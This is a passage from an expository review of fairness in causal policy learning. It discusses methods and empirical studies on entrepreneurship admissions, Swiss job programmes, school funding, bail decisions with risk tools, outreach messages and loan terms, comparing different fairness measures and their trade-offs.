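Viviano and Bradic designed their method to avoid making both groups worse off, following the medical principle "first do no harm." They discard every policy for which another available policy would be better for one group and no worse for the other. They then choose the least unfair of the remaining policies, which form the Pareto frontier. The user decides how to measure unfairness, such as by the difference in treatment rates, the difference in gains, or whether people could do better by misreporting their group.

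Each policy on the frontier maximises a weighted sum of the groups' gains,

α·W₁(π) + (1 − α)·W₀(π),

for some weight α between 0 and 1. A policy that maximises the overall average sets α to group 1's share of the population, so a small minority counts for little. Viviano and Bradic let α vary and select the value that leads to the least unfair policy. In practice they try a grid of weights, estimate the gains with a doubly robust method, and keep every policy that comes very close to the best score for at least one weight. An optimization program then finds the least unfair policy in this set.

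The learned policy's unfairness provably exceeds the lowest possible level on the true frontier by an amount that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. When unfairness is measured by differences in treatment rates and policies are not allowed to use group membership, no method can guarantee that this excess shrinks faster.

The data used to test the method cover 335 North American undergraduates who had reached the final round of applications to an entrepreneurship programme. About 27% were women and 53% entered the programme. The outcome counted as good is working in a start-up afterwards. Each policy could admit at most 150 people. The following results come from the analysis that used students' subject, experience, years to graduation, region and school rank.

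| Policy | Women in start-ups | Men in start-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 37.6% | 27.2% |
| Highest average, ignoring gender | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Highest average, ignoring gender, with women gaining at least as much as men | 33.1% | 26.5% |
| Smallest difference in treatment rates on the frontier | 43.3% | 20.8% |

The policy that requires a minimum gain for women is worse for both women and men than the policy with no constraint. This is the kind of harm the method is meant to prevent. Ignoring gender almost equalizes the results, but lowers women's rate by nearly nine points and raises men's by just over one.

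The policy with the smallest difference in treatment rates has the largest difference in results. The gap between women and men grows from 10 points to 22, and the overall rate falls from about 30% to 27%. Viviano and Bradic argue that an institution would struggle to justify a weight for each group to the public, and that their method avoids this by deriving the weights from the chosen fairness measure. But their method gave women a weight of 0.92. Since women made up about 27% of the students, this counts one woman's success about as much as 34 men's. The figure is not exact, because several weights can lead to the same policy, but an institution that adopted the policy would still have to defend a very strong preference for women.

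The data came from a real selection process without random assignment and included only about 90 women, so the individual percentages are uncertain.

The method has the opposite weakness when one policy is best for both groups. The frontier then contains only that policy, so the fairness measure does not affect the choice. In the free course example, the method would assign everyone to the course and leave a 10-point gap between women and men.

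### Pursuing both aims at once

Bian and colleagues reverse the order and put fairness first. Their method measures action unfairness, Δ₁, as the average squared difference between the chances of treatment for a woman and a man with the same features. Outcome unfairness, Δ₂, is the same calculation for their expected outcomes. A policy is efficient here if no other policy reduces one kind of unfairness without increasing the other.

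1. Use a model of expected outcomes to estimate both kinds of unfairness and the value of any candidate policy.
2. For a weight α, find the policies with the lowest value of max{α·Δ₁, (1 − α)·Δ₂}, and among those, the lowest Δ₁ + Δ₂.
3. Repeat this for a grid of weights, and allow a small margin for estimation error.
4. From all the policies found, choose the one with the highest estimated value.

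Step 2 uses a maximum because a weighted sum, though simpler, can miss good compromises, as an example in the paper's appendix shows.

| Policy | Action unfairness | Outcome unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0.70 |
| Q | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| R | 1.00 | 0.50 |

None of these is better than another on both counts. Q never has the lowest weighted sum, because it beats P only if action unfairness has a weight below about 9% and beats R only if that weight is above about 21%. If the weighted maximum replaces the sum and action unfairness has a weight of 60%, P scores 0.28, Q scores 0.264 and R scores 0.60, so the method finds Q, which has the lowest score.

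The guarantee is that the learned policy's value approaches that of the best policy in the fair set as the data grow. The bound is two-sided because a learned policy that is slightly less fair than intended may have a higher value than that best policy.

On the same entrepreneurship data, with room for 179 students and a different set of features, the unrestricted policy had an estimated success rate of 23%, action unfairness of 0.68 and outcome unfairness of 0.12. With the double fairness method, these figures were 22%, 0.09 and 0.06. For a yes-or-no rule, an action unfairness of 0.68 means changing only the recorded gender would reverse the decision for 68% of applicants. Policies that targeted just one of the two aims had success rates of only 15% and 16%. Without the limit on places, the best policy was to admit everyone, which satisfies action fairness without lowering the success rate.

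The institution's goal and the outcome that matters for fairness can differ. In a test on 18,276 Belgian car-insurance customers, the goal was the insurer's revenue, and fairness concerned the customers' benefit. The method cut action unfairness from 0.33 to 0.03 and outcome unfairness from 1.14 to 0.18, and lowered the estimated value to the insurer from −9.38 to −10.16. The data had no premiums, so the researchers generated them, partly on the basis of gender, which means the result demonstrates the method but is not evidence about real insurers.

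Putting fairness first can leave both groups worse off, which these tests do not measure. As Bian and colleagues point out, the method always selects a policy that satisfies both aims exactly if one exists. In the free course example, it would select the lottery, leaving both women and men with worse chances than they could have had.

### Matching the unemployed to courses in Switzerland

*Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* tested a simpler approach to action fairness that adjusts people's features before the policy is learned. It replaces each value with the one that has the same rank in the whole population as the original has within the person's group. For example, if a woman earned more than 60% of women, the method assigns her the earnings that exceed those of 60% of all jobseekers. Women and men then have the same distribution of adjusted earnings. The method adjusts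 each feature separately, so a combination of features may still reveal something about a person's group.

The study used the same Swiss unemployment records from 2003 as Zezulka and Genin, here covering 64,262 people. It set aside a fifth of them for evaluation. The outcome was the number of months in work over the 31 months after a programme began. The policies could use age, previous earnings and whether the person had a degree. The groups were Swiss women, Swiss men, foreign women and foreign men. Most of the policies were short decision trees, which a caseworker can read. The last column of the table shows the association between group and assigned programme on a scale from 0 to 1.

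| Policy | Months in work | Association with group |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' actual decisions | 14.53 | 0.065 |
| Best estimated programme for each person | 18.17 | 0.097 |
| Computer course for everyone | 17.87 | 0 |
| Tree that uses gender and nationality | 17.91 | 0.459 |
| Tree that ignores them | 17.88 | 0.266 |
| Tree with adjusted features and adjusted estimates of the outcomes | 17.88 | 0.077 |

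Ignoring gender and nationality removed less than half of the association, because earnings and age carry some of the same information. In two further versions of the analysis, which counted only later months of employment, the tree that did not use gender and nationality was less fair than the tree that did. The adjustment worked much better and hardly changed the average.

That average combines gains and losses. The adjusted tree gave 577 people one to two months less work each than the tree that ignored gender and nationality, and it gave 595 people a similar amount more. About 90% saw no change. Both affected groups tended to be older people with low previous earnings, so the adjustment mostly shifted opportunities among jobseekers with weak prospects.

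Fairness probably reduced the overall benefit so little here largely because of the setting. The simulation had no limit on places and assigned everyone to a programme, whereas only about a quarter of these people had actually been in one. Computer courses also appeared to suit almost everybody, and sending everyone on one would have come within 0.04 months of the best tree's result. When nearly everyone should get the same course, equal access requires few changes to the best assignment. The study gives little reason to expect such a small loss when places are scarce or when groups need different things.

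The adjusted policy also uses gender and nationality explicitly. To make the tree readable, the method converts each cutoff back into actual earnings, and the same rank corresponds to different earnings in each group. Two people with the same age, earnings and education may therefore get different courses because one is a Swiss man and the other a foreign woman. Bian and colleagues would say this violates action fairness, so a decision-maker has to choose between equal rates for groups and equal treatment for people with the same record.

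### Equal and preferential funding for schools

*Inherent Trade-offs in the Fair Allocation of Treatments* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2020) examines how much a policy can achieve if it may favour one group. The paper sorts people into cells with similar expected benefits and uses linear programming to find the treatment rates with the highest average outcome, subject to limits on the share of people treated, the gap in outcomes between groups, and the difference between the groups' treatment rates within any cell. Setting the last limit to zero gives equal treatment, and raising it allows what the paper calls affirmative action.

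Their artificial data illustrate the conflict. Without treatment, everyone's outcome is zero. With treatment, outcomes range from 0 to 1 in the unprotected group and from 0 to 1.4 in the protected group. If both groups must be treated at the same rate, any policy that helps people creates a gap in outcomes, so a rule that allows no gap would prevent all useful treatment. If the rates may differ, the office can treat everyone in the unprotected group and fewer people in the protected group, so that both groups average 0.5. This favors the unprotected group because it gains less from treatment.

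In an example with real data, He and colleagues used average test scores from about 2,000 US counties. The treatment was above-median school funding, and the two groups were counties with above-median and below-median shares of Black households. Counties with more Black households already had lower scores, so equal treatment could not meet some limits on the score gap, especially when few counties could get more money. Preferential treatment could meet more of these limits and raised the average score at a given limit. With funding for 40% of counties, the equal-treatment policy favoured California, Texas and Georgia, and the preferential policy also gave high priority to counties in Louisiana, Mississippi, Alabama and the Carolinas.

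The comparison depends on estimates of what more funding would do, based on records in which richer and poorer counties differ in many ways. It also treats each county as a unit, and a smaller gap between counties does not guarantee a smaller gap between Black and white pupils. Within a county, Black and white pupils may attend the same schools or very different ones.

### When one person's treatment affects others

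The calculations so far assume that a person's outcome depends only on their own treatment. This is often false for schools, since pupils may take classes at a nearby school. *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2018) develops a method that allows for such spillovers and limits how much anyone benefits from belonging to a privileged group.

They explain the limit with an invented housing subsidy that helps people move to a neighbourhood with good transport. Because of discrimination, it raises a minority member's income over ten years by $100,000 and a majority member's by $150,000. If there is money for one subsidy, a policy that maximises total income gives it to the majority member. The fairness constraint is

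E[Y(own group, z)] − E[Y(other group, z)] < τ for every person,

where z lists who gets the subsidy. It compares each person's expected outcome with what it would be if they belonged to the other group. With any limit τ below $50,000, the subsidy has to go to the minority member, because the majority member would gain too much from their group alone.

Spillovers can change the answer even without the constraint. In a second version, each subsidy to a majority member lowers the income of everyone without a subsidy by $10,000, for example because property prices fall in the area the person leaves. If this affects six other people, the majority member's subsidy produces a net gain of only $90,000, so the minority member's subsidy now adds more to total income.

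Kusner and colleagues applied their method to 345 high schools in New York City, with hypothetical funding for 25 calculus teachers. The outcome was the share of pupils who take a college entrance exam. They labelled each school by its largest racial group and allowed the effect of a calculus class to differ by label. In their model, a class also benefits nearby schools, by an amount that falls with distance. Each school benefits only from the most useful class in its neighbourhood, so a second one close by adds little.

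Without a fairness constraint, all 25 teachers went to majority-white schools. With a strict limit, they went to majority-Black and majority-Hispanic schools, some of them in low-income areas such as the North Bronx. Looser limits sent more of the teachers to majority-white schools. The allocation therefore depends almost entirely on the chosen limit, and the researchers suggest calculating the results for a range of limits so that officials can see the trade-off.

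The model rests on strong assumptions. It estimates the effect of a calculus class from schools that already offered one, and these may differ from other schools in ways that the few recorded features miss. It also requires a judgment about how a school would fare if its pupils were mostly of another race, which is harder to interpret than the same question about one applicant. But leaving out spillovers would mean assuming that a class at one school has no effect on neighbouring schools, which is less plausible.

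### Deciding what to equalize

Equal chances of treatment are easiest to defend when the treatment is valuable in itself or helps every group. They are also easy to check, and anti-discrimination law often concerns access. The main objection is that groups may need different things. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* gives the example of a course in the local language. Sending equal shares of native speakers and foreigners to it would waste the native speakers' time and could keep them out of work for longer. An office could equalize chances only among people who need the course, but it would then have to define need, which would move it towards measures such as principal fairness or benefit fairness.

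Equalizing gains suits an institution that considers itself responsible for its effects but not for people's starting points. In the job-training table, equalizing gains leaves the original 30-point gap in place and requires the office to move training places from Group B to Group A, where they lead to fewer jobs. If a treatment cannot help one group at all, the only way to equalize gains is to help nobody. Viviano and Bradic make the same point with a simple model in which treating no one has zero unfairness.

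Equal final outcomes appeal to people who think the gap itself is unjust, particularly if past discrimination caused it. Philosophers object that equality can be reached by levelling down, making the better-off worse off without helping anyone else. Kusner and colleagues mention a policy that crashes the economy so that everyone has zero income. Restricting the choice to the Pareto frontier rules out such cases, but it doesn't answer the harder objection that some people would be made worse off to correct a disadvantage they didn't cause. In the job-training example, equal outcomes leave 55 people in Group A with a job instead of 62, and the seven who lose out may have had nothing to do with Group B's disadvantage.

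Priority to the worst-off avoids levelling down, since it never counts a loss to the better-off as an improvement. In the lending simulation, the unrestricted policy was at least as good for the worse-off group as the max-min policy, and only the added requirement of action fairness ruled it out. But under strict priority, even a tiny gain to the worse-off group outweighs any loss to the other. An office that followed this rule would take a place from someone in Group A with a 60% chance of benefiting and give it to someone in Group B with a 1% chance, as long as Group B was behind.

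A more moderate version counts a job in Group B as worth, say, one and a half jobs in Group A. This seems the most reasonable of these options for a programme with scarce places, because it considers both the size of the gain and the recipient's need. It requires the institution to state a weight and defend it, but the alternatives need defending too, since a constraint on treatment rates or outcomes also implies a weight, as the entrepreneurship example shows.

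Any version that uses group averages can overlook individuals. Under the office's policy, 38 people in Group A have no job, and each is as badly off as the 56 people without jobs in Group B. If the aim is to help people with poor prospects, the office could give extra weight to anyone with a low predicted chance of work, regardless of group. That would still direct more help to Group B, since more of its members have poor prospects.

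## Recommendations, take-up and choices among several treatments

An employment office cannot make anyone attend a course, and its algorithm usually only advises a caseworker. Austria's profiling tool gave women and foreign citizens lower scores, and therefore lower priority for job training. The employment service answered that caseworkers would still make the decisions. Zhou (2023) points out in *Mind the Gap* that judging this answer requires knowing how recommendations affect caseworkers' decisions and how those decisions affect people's job prospects. The data protection authority stopped the tool. A court later overturned the authority's decision, but the data no longer existed.

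Several steps lie between a score and an outcome. The institution sets a cutoff that turns the score into a recommendation. An official follows or overrides the recommendation, and the person then accepts or declines the offer. The treatment can have an effect only after that. In the following invented example, the groups start out equal, and the gap between them grows at each step.

| Step | Group A | Group B |
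|---|---|---|
| Jobseekers | 100 | 100 |
| The tool recommends the course | 40 | 40 |
| Caseworkers follow the recommendation and offer a place | 36 | 30 |
| Caseworkers offer a place to someone else | 6 | 3 |
| All offers | 42 | 33 |
| Jobseekers who take the course | 35 | 22 |

The recommendations satisfy demographic parity exactly, but 35% of Group A and only 22% of Group B take the course. Caseworkers cause part of this gap, but even if they had made 42 offers in each group, seven percentage points would remain, because five in six people in Group A accept an offer, compared with two in three in Group B. An auditor who looked only at the tool would miss both problems, and they need different remedies, since new instructions for caseworkers won't help a parent who has no childcare during the course.

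### When officials follow advice selectively

Evidence from courts suggests that officials respond differently to the same advice depending on whom it concerns. *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2023) summarises two studies of judges. In Kentucky, judges were more likely to override a risk tool's recommendation for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. In Virginia, judges were more often lenient towards white defendants with high risk scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

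A tool that is fair by itself can therefore make decisions less fair. Suppose that caseworkers without a tool would offer a course to 50% of suitable jobseekers in Group A and 40% in Group B. A new tool recommends it to 60% in both groups. If caseworkers follow the tool for Group A and ignore it for Group B, the gap grows from 10 points to 20. A tool that recommends the course to 45% in both groups cannot widen the gap, whichever group caseworkers follow it for.

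Ge and colleagues prove when recommendations are safe in this sense, using equal opportunity as the measure. For every kind of person in the disadvantaged group, the tool must recommend the good decision at least as often as officials already make it, and for every kind of person in the advantaged group, at most as often. The gap between the groups under the tool's recommendations must also be no larger than the gap under the officials' decisions. To meet these conditions, the tool has to take group membership into account, and it cannot correct officials who are too strict with some members of the advantaged group. If the officials are already perfectly fair, the only safe tool is one that copies them.

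The researchers simulated several tools with Virginia sentencing records from 2000 to 2004, after estimating how each of 170 judges decided without a tool and when each judge followed one. The most accurate tool made sentencing less fair by race for 54% of the judges. A tool whose recommendations alone satisfied equal opportunity improved fairness on average but reduced it for 14% of judges. The safe tool reduced fairness for only two judges, and by a negligible amount. The comparison assumes that judges would follow a new tool in the same cases as the old one. That assumption is doubtful, but the safe tool's guarantee does not depend on it.

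### A randomized experiment with judges

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomized whether a judge received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA uses age and criminal history, but not race or gender, to score the risk that an arrestee will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula then combines the scores with other considerations into a recommendation. The main choice is between a signature bond, which releases the arrestee on a signed promise to return, and cash bail, which the arrestee must deposit with the court to go free.

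Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the judge only when the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in order of arrival, so prosecutors could not influence whether the judge received the PSA. The preliminary data cover the first hearings of 1,891 people, with a year of follow-up.

The judge had more than two options, so the analysis distinguished signature bonds, smaller cash bail (up to about $1,000) and larger cash bail. An arrestee's response type then depends on the mildest of these decisions that would prevent the bad outcome, which in this table is a missed court date.

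| Type | Signature bond | Smaller cash bail | Larger cash bail | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Appears | Appears | Appears | 67% |
| Easily preventable | Misses court | Appears | Appears | 6% |
| Preventable | Misses court | Misses court | Appears | 7% |
| Risky | Misses court | Misses court | Misses court | 20% |

These four types are the only ones if monotonicity holds, meaning that higher bail never causes anyone to miss court. Their shares can then be found by subtraction. By these estimates, 33% of arrestees would miss court if everyone got a signature bond and 27% would if everyone got smaller cash bail, so 6% are easily preventable. Imai and colleagues note that the assumption could fail, for example, if the strain of raising bail money led someone to break the rules.

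To measure how far the judge's decisions depart from principal fairness, the researchers used the largest gap between groups, among people of the same type, at any level of severity:

Δ_r(z) = max over d of |P(D(z) ≥ d | type r, group a) − P(D(z) ≥ d | type r, group b)|

Here D(z) is the judge's decision with the PSA (z = 1) or without it (z = 0), and d is a level of severity. In these data, the largest gap was always in the chance of getting any cash bail. If Δ_r(1) is larger than Δ_r(0), the PSA made decisions about people of type r less fair.

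Overall, the PSA hardly changed the judge's decisions. The judge imposed cash bail on 25% of arrestees without the PSA and 26% with it. The published counts give the following shares by group.

| Group | Cash bail without the PSA | Cash bail with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 20.9% | 16.2% |
| Men | 26.4% | 28.2% |
| White men | 24.1% | 26.6% |
| Non-white men | 28.7% | 29.9% |

Comparing defendants of the same response type gave similar results. Even without the PSA, the judge seemed more likely to impose cash bail on men than on women of the same type, and the PSA appeared to widen this gap. When the outcome was a new violent crime, the widening was statistically significant for every type except the safe one. The PSA did not widen or narrow the racial gap by a statistically significant amount, though the researchers examined this gap only among men because the data included too few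 women.

The gender finding needs more data. Almost all of the drop in cash bail for women came from non-white women, of whom 17 of 81 were given cash bail in one half of the experiment and 6 of 73 in the other. Only 109 of all the arrestees committed a new violent crime. The experiment randomized the PSA but not bail, so sorting people into types still requires assuming unconfoundedness. The judge had a police account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the arrestee's job and family, and the researchers could not include this information. When they allowed for some hidden influence of this kind, most results held, but the estimates for women often became very uncertain.

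*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) is a later analysis of the same trial that does not use response types. It counts a decision as correct if the judge gives a signature bond to someone who would behave well on it, or cash bail to someone who would not. Nobody can observe how an arrestee with cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, so the judge's error rate is unknown, but the PSA's effect on it can still be calculated. Suppose ten more people get signature bonds and behave well in the half of the trial with the PSA than in the half without it. Because of random assignment, both halves contain about the same number of people who would behave well on a signature bond, so about ten fewer of them must have received unnecessary cash bail in the half with the PSA.

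By this method, the PSA did not significantly change the judge's error rate, either overall or within any racial or gender group. The judge's decision differed from the PSA's recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge did not see it, and still in about 25% when the judge did. If the recommendations had been final, more people would have received unnecessary cash bail, especially non-white arrestees. A fairness audit of the PSA alone would therefore have overstated how harshly arrestees were treated.

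Even the judge's decision did not always determine who stayed in jail. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that some people pay cash bail and go free, while others stay in jail despite a signature bond because immigration or other authorities have asked the jail to hold them. The small overall effect in Dane County is also consistent with other research. Dyevre (2026) reports in *Man and Machine*, a review of AI in judicial decisions, that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

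### Choosing whom to encourage

If an institution controls only its recommendations, it needs a policy for those. Zhou calls this an encouragement policy. A letter that recommends a course teaches nobody anything, so it can improve a person's job prospects only by making them more likely to attend. Let κ(x) be the responsiveness of people with features x, meaning how much a recommendation raises their probability of treatment. The effect of the recommendation on the outcome is then

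s(x) = κ(x)·τ(x),

where τ(x) is the expected benefit of the treatment. If a letter raises attendance by 20 percentage points and the course raises the chance of a job by 30 points, the letter raises the chance of a job by 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 points.

The formula assumes unconfoundedness and that the recommendation has an effect only through treatment. Using it to plan a new policy also assumes that people will respond to recommendations as they did before. Zhou therefore considers the method most suitable for small changes to an existing system.

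An office that can send only a limited number of letters gets the most people into jobs by choosing those with the highest s(x). This can favour people who are easy to persuade over people who have more to gain. For someone with a responsiveness of 0.5 and an expected benefit of 0.2, a letter raises the chance of a job by 10 percentage points. For someone with a responsiveness of 0.2 and an expected benefit of 0.4, it raises the chance by only 8 points, although the course would help the second person twice as much. If members of one group respond less because they live far from the training centre, they will get fewer letters and fewer places even if the course would help them just as much.

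The fairness measure is the gap in take-up under policy π:

Δ_T(π) = E[T(π) | group a] − E[T(π) | group b]

This is action fairness applied to the treatments people receive. As in the method of Frauen and colleagues, the institution maximises the average outcome minus a penalty, λ·|Δ_T(π)|, subject to its limit on recommendations. Suppose group a is ahead, recommendations are unlimited and everyone responds positively to them. The best rule recommends the treatment to members of group a only if their expected benefit is above λ/p_a, and to members of group b only if theirs is above −λ/p_b, where p_a and p_b are the groups' shares of the population. If the groups are equally large and λ = 0.05, the cutoffs are 0.1 and −0.1. The rule would encourage some members of group b to take a treatment that makes people like them worse off on average, so an institution should check for this before it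 adopts a large penalty.

Zhou advises institutions to audit the unconstrained policy first and find out whether a gap between groups comes from responsiveness or from benefit. In a simulation where the benefit did not depend on group, removing a feature that predicted only responsiveness, such as a postcode, cut the gap from 12.3 points to 0.9 and reduced the policy's value by 1.4%.

One case study used a San Francisco trial of text messages sent to households on SNAP, the American food assistance programme. These households lose their benefits if they miss an eligibility interview. The message was the encouragement, the interview was the treatment, and keeping benefits into the next year was the good outcome. White recipients appeared to respond more to the messages than non-white recipients. Among the people whom the best policy would select, the benefit of an interview was similar for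 both groups, so most of the disparity came from responsiveness. Responsiveness was also less closely correlated with benefit from the interview among non-white recipients (a rank correlation of 0.45) than among white recipients (0.68).

These results suggest that the agency should improve its outreach, for example with help in other languages or easier scheduling. Sending targeted messages to at least a quarter of recipients would still improve the average outcome in both groups. However, the trial randomized the messages but not who attended an interview. People who expected to lose eligibility may have skipped theirs, which would make interviews look more beneficial than they were.

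In the second case study, the treatment is a burden. Judges in Cook County, Illinois, can release defendants under supervision with electronic monitoring, and recommendations about who should get it are based on a grid of risk scores. The bad outcome is a missed court date. Among released defendants, a policy that penalized the racial gap could substantially reduce supervision of non-white defendants while increasing it only slightly for white defendants. The gap between women and men could be reduced much less.

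Zhou also redesigned the grid. Because past recommendations followed fixed rules, the records do not show how judges would react to a recommendation for people who never received one. Zhou therefore assumes that judges' reactions change gradually as the scores change, and calculates the largest gap in supervision that this assumption allows.

| Grid | Largest possible gap in supervision |
|---|---|
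| Existing grid | 5.7 points |
| Redesigned to reduce missed court dates and supervision | 2.5 points |
| Redesigned, with separate grids by age | 2.2 to 2.3 points |

The redesigned grid more than halved the possible gap without any explicit fairness requirement. It was not allowed to recommend strict supervision for more people than before. The gap was still only 2.6 points after allowing for unrecorded influences on judges' decisions. The redesign is promising, but no court has tested it, and it depends on judges continuing to respond to recommendations as they did in the past.

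### Loan terms and other details of a decision

Most decisions involve more than a yes or no. A bank also sets the size, length and interest rate of a loan, and an employer sets hours and pay. Suppose a bank approves the same share of creditworthy women and men, but lends the men 20,000 dollars over four years and the women 10,000 over one year. The bank satisfies equal opportunity, but the women get half as much money and must repay about 833 dollars a month before interest, compared with 417 for the men.

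Majumdar and colleagues argue that many fairness studies treat a loan's terms as features of the applicant, like income. The bank chose the terms, so they belong with its decisions. Their framework separates the terms from the applicant's features and defines four measures for approved applicants.

| Measure | What it compares or counts |
|---|---|
| Total treatment disparity | A person's actual terms, and the terms they would have received in the other group, with income and other features changed accordingly |
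| Direct treatment disparity | The same comparison, with the person's own income and other features |
| Total disparity effect | The share of people whose outcome would change under the first set of alternative terms |
| Direct disparity effect | The share of people whose outcome would change under the second set |

The calculation uses a neural network that can run in both directions. It first infers the unrecorded individual factors that would explain a person's data. It then changes the person's gender and predicts new terms from the same factors. Finally, it restores the person's original gender and predicts the outcome under the new terms.

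Tests of the framework used mortgage records from New York and Texas and two consumer lending datasets, Home Credit and German Credit. The next table shows how much larger the typical woman's loan would have been if the lender had treated her as a man.

| Dataset | Total disparity | Direct disparity |
|---|---|---|
| New York mortgages | $30,000 | $7,000 |
| Texas mortgages | $19,000 | $3,000 |
| Home Credit | 7,834 rupees | −797 rupees |
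| German Credit | 272 marks | 133 marks |

In the mortgage data, most of the gap came through income and other features, and the direct effect of gender was much smaller. A model that chose whom to approve under equalized odds barely changed the disparity, which was $28,000 in New York and $21,000 in Texas. The outcome recorded was whether the bank and the applicant agreed on a loan, so the records do not show whether women would have repaid the larger sums.

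The two consumer datasets do record repayment, and in them the larger loans seem to have harmed some men. In German Credit, 12% of the men who defaulted would have repaid on the terms that women received, while 1% of the men who repaid would have defaulted on those terms. In Home Credit, the figures were 2.5% and close to zero. Majumdar and colleagues therefore corrected the records by giving men the terms they would have received as women. In German Credit, this lowered the men's expected interest from 496 to 394 marks and the bank's expected loss on a default from 1,164 to 940 marks.

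That correction is open to question. A smaller loan automatically costs less interest and exposes the bank to a smaller loss, but a man who needed the full sum may not be better off with less. The correction also leaves women with the smaller loans that raised the concern.

The estimates are also uncertain because they assume there are no unrecorded influences and ignore interest rates, which the lending datasets leave out. German Credit contains only 1,000 loans, so its percentages may represent a handful of people. The study shows that yes-or-no audits can miss large differences in loan terms, but it is weaker evidence of how many defaults those differences caused. Similar studies in other fields need better records. The COMPAS data do not include bail terms, and the infant health data used by Madras and colleagues record a whole programme of care as a single yes or no.

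### Fairness measures for more than two options

All the main measures have a version for several treatments, but some become much harder to use.

| Measure | Requirement with several treatments | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Each treatment goes to the same share of every group | Groups may need different treatments |
| Outcome fairness | The policy gives every group the same average outcome | It needs a reliable estimate for each treatment |
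| Equal accuracy | The policy picks the best treatment equally often in each group | The second-best choice counts the same as the worst |
| Counterfactual equalized odds | People with the same baseline outcome get each treatment at the same rate in each group | There must be an obvious baseline |
| Benefit fairness | People with the same expected benefit from every treatment get each treatment at the same rate in each group | Few people match on every benefit |
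| Principal fairness | People with the same outcome under every treatment get each treatment at the same rate in each group | The number of response types grows very quickly |

The first two are the most practical, because they do not require knowing how the same person would fare under several treatments. The Swiss studies of unemployment programmes already used them this way. Benefit fairness could use Lear and Zhang's graded comparison, but the user would have to decide how to combine a difference in the benefit of a computer course with a difference in the benefit of a language course.

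Principal fairness becomes impractical soonest as treatment options are added. With a yes-or-no outcome, K options produce 2^K response types. Zezulka and Genin's simulation has six programmes and the option of none, which gives 128 types. A jobseeker's record rules out half of these, leaving 64. If the outcome has three levels instead of two, the total rises from 128 to 2,187.

Monotonicity reduced the types in Dane County from 8 to 4 because the judge's options had a natural order of severity. With seven ordered options, it would leave 8 types instead of 128. But unemployment programmes have no such order, since a language course may help someone whom a computer course would not, and vice versa. Monotonicity may not hold even for loan sizes, because a larger loan may let one borrower start a profitable business and push another into default. An office could sort its programmes into "training"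 and "no training" to make principal fairness usable, but it would then miss a policy that sends one group to the good courses and the other to the useless ones.
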